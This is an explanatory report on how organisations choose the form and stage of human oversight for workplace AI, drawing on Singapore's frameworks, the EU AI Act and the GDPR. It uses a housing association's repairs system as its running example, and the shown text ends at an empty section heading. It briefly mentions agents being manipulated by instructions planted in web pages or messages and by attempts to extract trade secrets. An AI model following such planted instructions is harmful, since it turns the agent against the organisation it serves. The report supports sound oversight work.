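# Choosing the Form and Stage of Human Oversight for AI at Work

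## What human oversight is, and the forms and stages it can take

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is assigned work in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. An organisation that uses such a system has to decide who checks it, how closely and at what stage. For example, a housing association, a non-profit landlord, might use an AI system to read tenants' repair reports, rate how urgent each one is and book contractors. The association could hold every booking until a repairs coordinator approves it. It could let the system make bookings by itself while the coordinator watches on a screen and cancels any that look wrong. Or it could have someone review the bookings at the end of each month. A tenant with a gas leak may wait longer if every booking needs approval, but with a monthly review, nobody will notice a wrong rating until weeks after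 the tenant needed the repair.

### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of oversight from a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, the organisation has to name the people who do it, train them and give them a place in its structure. A plumber who notices an absurd booking and rings the office has helped, but this isn't oversight under the definition because nobody gave the plumber the job of checking bookings.

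Human oversight consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing what the system does and produces, and comparing it with a benchmark such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on what the person finds, by correcting a result, halting the process, passing the case to someone senior, or sending the system back for retraining. After monitoring, the person judges how serious the risk is, and may well decide not to intervene.

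A person overseeing an AI system needs both to understand what it is doing and to have the power to intervene, because neither is much use alone. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a laboratory that tests AI agents, which are systems that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out through other software. They point out that a pause button helps only a user who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. Conversely, spotting every wrong booking is little use to a coordinator who has no authority to cancel any of them.

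Gaube and colleagues also split oversight into layers, with examples from hospital radiology. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient before it does harm. In the systemic layer, a system designer looks across many cases for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and retrains the system. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by using patients' reports to order a retraining. One person may hold several of these roles. For example, the radiologist who overrides a report can also tell the designers that the same mistake keeps coming back. At the housing association, the coordinator would cancel a bad booking, while a software team might find, by comparing many bookings, that the system underrates damp every autumn.

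Writers disagree about how to distinguish "oversight" from the closely related term "control". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during the system's work, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the event. By their usage, the coordinator who cancels a booking in time is exercising control, though Gaube and colleagues would call this real-time oversight. The standards bodies tend to use "oversight" more broadly. In the draft of ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), "human oversight" covers both human control and monitoring. A European draft, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is to supply its own terminology.

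The wide sense is more practical for planning a workplace, because the same member of staff usually does both. But Manheim and Homewood are right that oversight prevents nothing unless it comes with some control, meaning the power to block, change or stop what the system does. Control can also exist with nobody present, as with a spending cap in the booking software.

### In, on, over and out of the loop

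The usual names for the forms of oversight describe where a person stands relative to a loop. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), "human in the loop" has taken on meanings from at least three traditions. In aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply responses that developers can use for further training. A supplier who promises "a human in the loop" could mean any of these. *Humanwashing* (2026) is more critical, arguing that placing a human in, on or next to the loop gives a reader little information about who controls what.

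Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the picture with the causal question of whether the process produces a result if the person does nothing.

If the answer is no, the person is **in the loop**, and nothing takes effect until that person acts. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive, because the result can't be produced without the human contribution, and compare it to a gate. If the answer is yes, but a person watching can stop or correct the system, that person is **on the loop**. Baum and Laux call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

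A person **over the loop** sets the limits within which the system works and reviews overall results rather than individual cases. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, gives the example of an AI system that decides employees' salary increases. The overseer checks only that the increases as a whole stay within a defined level of parity.

**Out of the loop** means that no person checks single decisions or can interrupt them. The standard example, an online shop's product recommendations, appears in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). Nobody looks at single decisions with over the loop either, but someone is responsible for the limits and the totals.

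"Over the loop" is the least settled of the four terms. The PDPC treats it as another name for "on the loop" and gives the example of a driver who changes the settings of a satnav during the trip. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, describes it as strategic oversight without granular control, closely related to "on the loop". Baum and Laux have no separate term and class both setting rules in advance and periodic review as "on the loop", in its "anticipatory" and "asynchronous" modes. That is consistent with their causal test, but it gives the same name to the work of a coordinator who must sit at a screen all day and a manager who reads a monthly summary, which an employer has to staff very differently.

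The causal test helps to classify borderline cases. Suppose the repairs system displays each booking for ten minutes and then sends it unless the coordinator objects. The coordinator is on the loop, although this feels like approval, because the booking still goes out if they are on the phone for a quarter of an hour. If their approval were required, it would wait. A well-known scale of automation levels from 2000 puts the two arrangements on neighbouring steps. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between those steps. When staff are busy, requiring approval creates a backlog, while a timed veto lets actions go ahead unchecked.

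Batch review is harder to classify. Baum and Laux class decisions that go out only after a periodic review as on the loop "with latency", because the reviewer can still step in before they take effect. By their own definition, however, a batch that is held until someone signs it has a gate. Whether a batch has a gate therefore depends on whether it can go out when the reviewer is absent.

The form of oversight can also vary between decisions made by the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving vehicle that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person may still adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. Saying that a system has "a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete without specifying the decision.

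Whether a person is overseeing a process or is in the loop also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can describe it as an automated process that a person oversees, or as a single process with a person in the loop. They leave the choice to management but ask management to write it down, since it affects how people run the line.

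The gate is not necessarily the safest form of oversight. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop by definition, but Baum and Laux argue that this person is not an overseer. They go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, because they see an approver as part of the process who may lack the distance to judge it. Most organisations will find that too strict. An approver whose assigned task includes looking for errors fits Gaube and colleagues' definition, and Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles. The warning still applies, because approvers do miss errors, and knowing the form alone is not enough to tell how many.

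### The stages, and how they combine with the forms

The stage of oversight is the point in the work at which a person checks. There are five:

- before deployment, when people test the system and decide what it may do;
- at the plan, when the system has proposed its steps and taken none of them;
- before an action, when one particular step is about to take effect;
- while it runs;
- afterwards, from logs, samples or complaints.

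Passi and Singh use a similar sequence for agents, with review possible before the user hands over the task, during planning, during execution and at the output. A system that only returns a score has hardly any planning stage to review, but for an agent, this can be the stage where catching a misunderstanding takes the least effort.

Form and stage are separate choices. The lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished them in a talk that appears in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. She added two questions that people tend to treat as part of form or stage: whether the person checks every output or only a sample, and whether the check always happens or only when an affected person asks for it. Manheim and Homewood likewise record the timing of a measure and the type of human involvement as separate entries. The grid below shows the combinations for the repairs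 desk.

| Stage | In the loop | On the loop | Over the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | The system stays off until a manager signs the test results | The launch goes ahead on Monday unless a manager objects | A manager sets which repairs the system may book, and up to what price |
| At the plan | The coordinator approves tomorrow's schedule before any booking | The schedule takes effect at six unless the coordinator changes it | A manager sets how many urgent slots every schedule must keep free |
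| Before an action | The coordinator approves each booking | Each booking goes out after ten minutes unless the coordinator vetoes it | A manager's price cap blocks any booking above it |
| While it runs | The system stops at an unclear report and waits for an answer | The coordinator watches the live list and halts a job | A manager follows the hourly totals and tightens the limits |
| Afterwards | Not possible: the booking has taken effect | The coordinator goes through yesterday's bookings and reverses wrong ones | A manager reviews the month's figures for patterns |

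The table has no column for "out of the loop" because nobody acts on individual decisions at any stage in such a system, although the system may well have passed a test before deployment. Only one cell is impossible by definition, because a person cannot be necessary to a result that already exists.

Checks made before a result takes effect can prevent harm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because the operator can still step in before anyone is harmed. Later checks can cover far more work but are limited in what they can correct. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who reviewed logs of chats between an AI learning assistant and 159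 students. By the time a tutor found a bad explanation, the student had already read it, so the tutors could influence only the assistant's future answers. The course team used their feedback to update the model once in three months.

In practice, organisations combine different forms and stages of oversight. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) covers a public collection of automated workflows for AI systems that write software. Of these workflows, 36% include human approval, mostly where an action is destructive, touches live systems, spends money or reaches outside the organisation.

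### Safety, performance and output

The reason for mixing forms of oversight is that human review has drawbacks. Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Adding a person can also make the results worse. The EDPS briefing quotes legal scholars who warn of hybrid systems in which human slowness delays the machine and human bias makes it less consistent. A later checklist, EDPS (2026), therefore calls for oversight in proportion to the risk and states that lower-risk uses may justify lighter approaches.

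Human oversight can affect safety, performance and output. Safety is how rarely and how mildly the work harms people. Performance is how often the person and the system together get the task right. Output is how much usable work they finish in a given time. Gaube and colleagues recognise that an organisation may pursue several goals at once, for instance safety first and efficiency second, but these goals can conflict.

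Some invented figures for the repairs desk illustrate this. Out of 1,000 reports, the system alone rates 950 correctly. Of its 50 errors, 10 are hazards rated as routine and 40 are routine jobs rated as urgent. The association then puts the coordinator in the loop. The coordinator catches 8 of the 10 hazards but, to be careful, also marks as urgent 8 routine jobs that the system had rated correctly. Dangerous errors fall from 10 to 2, so safety improves, but the total number of errors is still 50, so performance stays at 95%. If 300 reports arrive each day and each approval takes two minutes, one coordinator working seven hours can approve only 210, so output falls by 30%. The 90 reports left over each day reduce the safety gain, because any gas leak among them has to wait until someone reads it.

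## Describing the intended use and what an error would cost

Approving every booking at the repairs desk would stop some dangerous errors but create a queue. To judge whether this is worth the delay, the association first has to write down the system's intended use, meaning the task, users, setting and conditions for which it deploys the system. It then has to list the ways the system could go wrong and what each kind of mistake would do to a tenant.

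### Writing down the use

The PDPC advises organisations to start with their purpose for using AI, such as consistent decisions, lower costs or more choice for customers. They can then weigh it against the risks. The purpose also affects the choice of oversight, because checking can cancel the benefit the organisation wanted. If the association bought the system so that tenants could get a booking at night, having a coordinator approve bookings only from nine to five removes most of the benefit.

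For the rest of the description, Gaube and colleagues provide a documentation template. Its first part covers the task, the AI system, the people who use it or feel its effects, and the organisation around them. Later parts cover the oversight itself. With foreseeable misuse and the system's permissions written out separately, there are six entries to complete:

1. The task, with its goal and a measure of success. The repairs system rates reports and books contractors, and someone should attend every hazard within four hours.
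2. The users, with their skills and authority. The coordinator knows the buildings well but is not a gas engineer.
3. The people affected, including those who never touch the system. A leak also endangers the neighbours, and some tenants will describe a fault badly or in a second language.
4. Foreseeable misuse. Tenants may learn that the word "gas" brings someone sooner, and a manager may start using the ratings to decide which tenants complain too much.
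5. What the system can read and what it can change. It reads reports and addresses, writes to the contractors' diary and can commit up to £500 a job.
6. How much it decides for itself, and where it is known to be weak. It may follow a fixed procedure or choose its own steps.

The entry for users matters because the risk of the same technology can depend on who uses it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a software company, Stability Solutions, that runs 26 agents for its own staff and gives them access to as much company information as possible. When the company built an agent called Howard to answer questions from outsiders, it gave Howard a separate, curated set of information. Employees also vet each outsider's message before Howard receives it, since a stranger might try to extract trade secrets.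 A description reading only "chatbot for enquiries" would not have suggested putting a human check on incoming messages.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two people were formally overseeing the same decisions, so each could leave the problem to the other. The exercise also needed people who do the work, people who understand the technology and people who know the rules. The hiring case is evidence that the template reveals gaps, but Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether organisations that use it make fewer errors.

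### Recording what each error would cost

An overall error rate is a poor guide to oversight because it adds together mistakes that have little in common. For each kind of error, the association needs to record how severe the harm is, how likely the error is, whether anyone can reverse it, how long it takes to do harm, how many cases it affects, and whether a person could recognise it. The table does this for the two kinds of error in the earlier invented figures, at 300 reports a day, and for a tendency to underrate damp in autumn.

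| | Hazard rated as routine | Routine job rated as urgent | Damp rated slightly too low every autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Injury or death | A wasted call-out fee | Illness from mould |
| Probability | 10 in 1,000 reports | 40 in 1,000 reports | Unknown until someone compares seasons |
| Reversibility | The rating, but not an injury | Until the contractor sets off | The repair, but perhaps not the illness |
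| Time until harm | Minutes to hours | Hours | Weeks |
| Volume | 3 a day | 12 a day | Most damp reports of the season |
| Could a person recognise it? | Usually, if the tenant mentioned the danger | Usually, from the report | Not from any single report |

Severity and probability together give the expected harm, which is the most any check could prevent. They should still have separate entries, because a frequent small loss and a rare disaster can have the same expected harm, yet the association can absorb wasted call-out fees for years but not a death.

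Checking an AI's action afterwards is useful only if the action can be reversed. IMDA compares an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. It also warns that a change may be hard to undo because it leads to something else, such as a contract or a sale. For example, if an agent books a contractor by mistake, the booking is easy to delete, but the contractor may already have turned down other work.

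Watching an AI system gives no protection if an error causes harm before a person can notice it, decide what to do and act. In that case, the organisation has to rely on something it did earlier, such as testing the system or limiting what it can do. There are weeks to correct an error about damp, but a gas leak at two in the morning may cause harm before anyone can wake the person on call.

The volume of output affects how much of it a person can read and how far an error spreads before someone stops it. With agents, errors can spread further because each step feeds the next. In IMDA's supply chain example, an agent makes up an inventory figure, and later steps result in orders that are far too large or too small.

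The last row is the easiest for organisations to leave out. According to Gaube and colleagues, catching errors depends on how detectable they are, on the overseer's ability to identify them and on whether the available interventions work. A reviewer may miss an error because the decisive fact isn't on the screen, or because recognising it takes knowledge they don't have. Other errors are visible only across many decisions, so someone who approves them one at a time could find nothing wrong. The PDPC gives the example of a popular system for recommending shares, which may make the market more volatile if enough investors follow it at the same time.

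### Singapore's matrix of 2020 and the companies that used it

The PDPC's 2020 framework condenses this kind of assessment into a four-cell matrix based on the probability that a decision harms an individual or organisation and the severity of that harm. Each is rated low or high. Organisations define harm for themselves, since a wrong diagnosis in a hospital does very different harm from a wrong suggestion in a clothes shop.

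The PDPC applies the matrix to an online shop's recommendations, its usual example of people out of the loop. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so people can stay out of the loop whether bad recommendations are rare or common. The PDPC does not work through the high-severity cells in the same way. Its companion *Compendium of Use Cases* places the three forms of oversight on a single scale, from out of the loop when severity and probability are low, through over the loop, to in the loop when both are high. That scale gives no clear answer for a rare catastrophe, which is high in severity but low in probability.

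Grab, a ride-hailing company, uses AI to match passengers with drivers more than 5,000 times a minute. Even if each check took only ten seconds, Grab would need more than 800 people checking at any moment. A poor match also does little or no harm to life. For these reasons, Grab chose to have people out of the loop, while continuously reviewing the model's performance. Under the definitions used here, that review makes the arrangement closer to over the loop, if someone is responsible for acting on the results.

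Suade Labs sells software that helps financial institutions work out what regulations require of them and produce the necessary reports. It puts a person in the loop for the results because a wrong suggestion could lead to a costly breach of the rules, and because interpreting the results takes legal or policy knowledge. It has people over the loop for tuning the model. Suade normally sets the model to prefer false alarms to missed items, but it found in its research that some users wanted the opposite, so a person adjusts the balance. The product has two forms of oversight because misreading a rule is a different kind of error from choosing an inconvenient setting.

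DBS Bank's case is the most instructive. An older system without AI produced alerts about possible money laundering, many of them false, and staff had to review them by hand. DBS added a model that estimates how likely each alert is to be false. Staff now skip the alerts that the model classifies as false with high confidence. They review those with low confidence, and examine alerts with a high risk rating in detail. DBS, which considered the matrix among other things, calls this approach human-over-the-loop.

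That label covers two arrangements. Staff individually review the alerts that reach them, but not those the model dismisses. Wrongly dismissing an alert is the more worrying error, because a launderer has no reason to complain about it. Before relying on the model, DBS ran it alongside the existing process for four months, on about 4,600 alerts, and it now tracks the model's performance monthly. Those are sensible precautions, but the PDPC doesn't publish how many suspicious cases the model dismissed, so an outsider can't tell how much safety the bank gave up to save time.

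All three companies looked beyond the matrix. Grab considered volume, Suade considered expertise, and DBS considered the model's confidence. The PDPC acknowledges the need for this, describing probability and severity as generally two of the more important factors and listing others in a footnote: the nature of the harm, its reversibility, people's ability to obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. The last of these could completely change which form of oversight is appropriate, so it deserves to appear beside the matrix rather than in a footnote.

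### What the 2026 framework adds for agents

The 2020 matrix was designed for systems that produce a decision or a recommendation. An agent also takes actions, often many in a row, and the organisation may not know in advance which ones. IMDA's framework for agents still treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, but it lists factors to consider for each.

Impact depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, how many kinds of action it can take, and how easily those actions can be undone. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to decide, the complexity of the task and the number of interacting parts. It is also higher when an outside supplier runs the agent and the organisation can't see what happens inside it. Exposure to outside material also raises likelihood,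 because someone can plant instructions in a web page or message that the agent then follows. At the repairs desk, every tenant's report is outside material.

People tend to use "autonomous" to mean two different things, which IMDA usefully separates. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is how much it can decide about the way it pursues a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A software agent that may search and read any file, but can't alter one or reach the internet, has a good deal of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, has a larger action-space and less autonomy.

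The distinction gives an organisation a second way to reduce harm. If the association worries about expensive mistakes, it can have someone approve every booking, or it can lower the system's spending cap from £500 to £200, which takes no reviewer's time. IMDA prefers such hard limits to written instructions telling an agent what to avoid, and suggests adding human review where the limits are less reliable.

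IMDA then distinguishes four levels of human involvement, which correspond only loosely to the forms of oversight:

| IMDA's level | What the person does | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | In the loop |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as a payment, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | In the loop for those steps, on the loop for the rest |
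| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database | In the loop for those steps only |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit actions afterwards | On, over or out of the loop, depending on whether the observer can interrupt and who reviews the results |

Human involvement enters the assessment twice, as a safeguard and as part of what defines an agent's autonomy. Because autonomy is one of the factors that raise the likelihood of harm, an organisation that scores the risk with a reviewer already in mind will get a low score that is valid only if the reviewer is effective. It is safer to score the use first as if nobody were checking, and then consider how a reviewer would change the score.

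Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's collection, came close to doing this when it built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, it scored every type of request on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort requests into three tiers. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of cases biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs, but IMDA gives no error rates for any tier, so the case does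 not prove that the method works.

In October 2026, Singapore's government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A week later it launched a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. A good description of the intended use will therefore also help with testing.

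### Whether a person would catch the error

The value of case-by-case approval depends on how much harm an error does and whether a reviewer would notice it. Probability and severity measure only the harm.

Suppose two kinds of error each occur once in 1,000 cases and each cost £100,000. They belong in the same cell of the matrix, and each has an expected cost of £100 per case. In the first, the tenant describes a gas leak and the system underrates it, and a reviewer catches 80% of these errors. In the second, there is a gas leak but the tenant reports only a cold radiator, and a reviewer catches 5%. Requiring a reviewer to approve every case saves £80 per case on the first error and £5 on the second. If each check costs £10 in wages and delay, approval is well worth having against the first error and wasteful against the second. The saving is probability × severity × detection rate. The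 matrix supplies the probability and severity, but the detection rate has to be measured.

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) rate an AI system on two dimensions. The first is how much weight its output carries compared with other evidence. The second is the consequence of a wrong decision, which includes how severe and probable the error is and how easily it can be detected before it does harm. They combine the two ratings in a nine-cell grid to find the level of risk. The highest risk calls for a "human-in-command", who holds the authority to decide while the system only provides support. Medium risk calls for a person in the loop, and lower risk for a person on the loop. Bank loans fall in the highest group. Predictions of which students will drop out are medium risk, so counsellors review them before acting. A clinic's appointment system is lower risk and needs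 only someone to monitor it.

Influence is a worthwhile addition, because an error matters less when the decision also rests on other evidence. The treatment of detectability is less convincing. In conventional risk scoring, a harder-to-detect error counts as a greater risk. Here a greater risk leads to more human involvement, so the method would most strongly recommend a reviewer where the reviewer is least likely to notice an error. None of the three worked examples rates detectability separately, which hides the problem.

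Kandikatla and Radeljić want human confirmation or human authority for safety-critical manoeuvres in self-driving vehicles, such as avoiding a collision. An error there would be severe, but a driver who had to confirm an emergency stop would often do so after the crash. The PDPC considers a person in the loop impractical in driverless vehicles. For safety-critical systems, it advises that a person should be able to take control, with enough information to decide well, and that the system should be able to shut down safely where human control isn't possible.

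Human intervention can also do harm, and a score for the system's own errors doesn't include that harm. Callsign, which checks the identities of banks' customers, notes in the PDPC collection that disrupting a corporate customer's transaction could have serious consequences. A bank may therefore choose less human intervention for corporate payments than for retail ones, even though corporate payments are presumably larger.

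A practical test is to write next to each error what the reviewer would know that the system doesn't. Kandikatla and Radeljić have a good answer for loans, where the officer may know that an applicant has recently changed jobs or is in temporary difficulty. For the radiator report, the coordinator has the same few words as the system. If the reviewer would know nothing more than the system, requiring their approval is justified only if they judge the same facts better, and the organisation should check that they do.

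A safety manager could object that this reasoning is dangerous. If an error could kill someone and no reviewer would notice it, it is hardly acceptable to let the system run alone just because review is useless. The severity of the error may be a reason to slow the system down or not to use it at all.

The objection is right, and Singapore's guidance supports it. The PDPC tells organisations to consider alternatives without AI when the cost of using it ethically exceeds the expected benefit. IMDA adds that agents don't suit every use and that a fixed workflow may work better for some. Dayos acted on the same view when it kept its agent away from security changes.

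Slowing down can make a hidden error recognisable, for example if the coordinator has time to ring the tenant and ask whether there is a smell of gas. It also limits how many errors occur before the first complaint arrives, although a cap on bookings per hour would do that without a reviewer. Severe errors are therefore a reason to restrict the use. Approval by someone who sees only the same screen and has twenty seconds to decide is a weak restriction, and it may reassure people enough that nobody looks for a better one.

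Refusing the system can also cause harm, because people made mistakes before it arrived. If coordinators working alone underrated 15 hazards in every 1,000 reports and the system underrates 10, going back to the old method would put more tenants in danger. The association should therefore record the errors of its existing process in the same table. It can also keep some reports out of the system. A form could ask every tenant about gas, smoke and exposed wiring, and send anyone who ticks a box straight to the emergency line without a rating. The remaining reports would carry less risk, and the association could choose their oversight separately, within whatever the law requires, since the EU's AI Act ties oversight of high-risk systems to the level of risk.

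## Finding what the law already fixes

The law rules out some forms of oversight for some uses, however well they would do on safety, performance or output. For example, an employer in the European Union (EU) usually may not let software reject job applicants by itself, even if it calculates that the software would cost less and make fewer mistakes than its recruiters. Removing such options before comparing the rest saves work.

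The description of the intended use should already contain the facts that determine which rules apply:

- where the organisation and the affected people are;
- whether the use appears on a statutory list of high-risk uses;
- whether the system makes, or strongly shapes, an important decision about an individual;
- whether the affected people are workers, who often have extra rights.

The law leaves most options open for a repairs desk. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes ranking emergency calls for fire and ambulance crews, but not booking plumbers. The list also includes hiring, which data protection law restricts too.

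### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education and access to essential services. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. Not every system in a listed field is high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, but never a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate them, as a system that ranks job applicants does.

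Article 14 covers human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*, wording as of 27 July 2026). Its first paragraph requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Testing before deployment therefore can't be the only oversight.

The second paragraph sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It doesn't include accuracy or output as aims in themselves, so a reviewer who speeds up hiring but lets discrimination through has not met the aim.

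The third paragraph requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The proportionality requirement supports checking a system that rejects applicants more closely than one that only sorts them by date, but it doesn't set out which form of oversight each level of risk requires.

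The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| What Article 14(4) requires | What it could mean for a system that ranks applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | The recruiter knows that it handles career breaks badly, and can see when scores suddenly drop |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it | Training and screen design remind the recruiter that a high score proves nothing |
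| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether "70" means a 70% match or a place above 70% of applicants |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system, in any particular situation | The recruiter can invite the applicant in 390th place |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The recruiter can halt the ranking without losing applications |

These four paragraphs don't require a person to approve every result. A recruiter can meet their requirements either in the loop or on the loop. Having people over the loop is harder to defend as the only safeguard, because a manager who sees only monthly totals can't override a particular result. Leaving people out of the loop fails, because nobody can do anything on the list.

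Only the fifth paragraph fixes a form, a stage and a number of reviewers. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule does not cover a door scanner that only confirms an employee is who they claim to be.

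The word "separately" matters because a second check adds almost nothing if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer notices 80% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If both reviewers mistake the same close resemblances for matches, or the second copies the first, they could both miss nearly 20%.

### The employer's duties and the dates

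An organisation that uses a high-risk system is its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that assigns oversight to a trainee who may not contradict the software breaks this rule, even if the software has a well-designed override button.

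The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. It must also tell job applicants that the system is helping to decide about them.

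Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's measures. They can decide who does the checking and on which shift, but they can't drop a check that the provider's instructions require. An employer should therefore read the instructions before buying, because they may require more review than the employer has staff for.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* shows the same dates. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement partly to delayed technical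 standards and guidance. The European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue final ones.

The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs hiring software in November 2027 might therefore avoid Article 26 for years, but systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is a poor basis for planning, because suppliers update hiring software often and an update could count as a significant change.

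### When a score counts as the decision

For hiring in the EU, the more urgent law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, give online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the right works as a prohibition in principle, so an applicant doesn't have to invoke it.

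The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

An organisation might try to stay outside Article 22 by having a person give the final approval. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave only a broad outline and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

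The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it. The Court of Justice closed the gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it (Michalsons' wording) to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The finding rested on the fact that, in practice, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case then went back to Germany to settle whether a national exemption covered the scoring.

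The judgment concerned a credit agency and a separate lender, so applying it to recruitment software means arguing by analogy, though the analogy is close. If recruiters reject nearly everyone the software ranks low without looking at much else, a court could treat the ranking as the decision.

A high rate of agreement alone doesn't prove this. When a system is right 98% of the time, a careful reviewer will agree with it in about 98% of cases, which is close to the rate for someone who approves everything. To tell them apart, an employer needs to know whether the reviewer examined anything besides the score, and what they did when the score was wrong.

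The 2025 EDPS briefing recommends treating a system as autonomous wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The briefing expressly offers no legal interpretation, but its recommendation is a prudent way to read the SCHUFA judgment. The briefing gives the example of Poland's employment service, which used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override the category, but in practice they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

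Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would move it away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise draft among the member states then appeared to drop the change. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when White & Case described the AI Omnibus in the summer of 2026.

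### Platform workers

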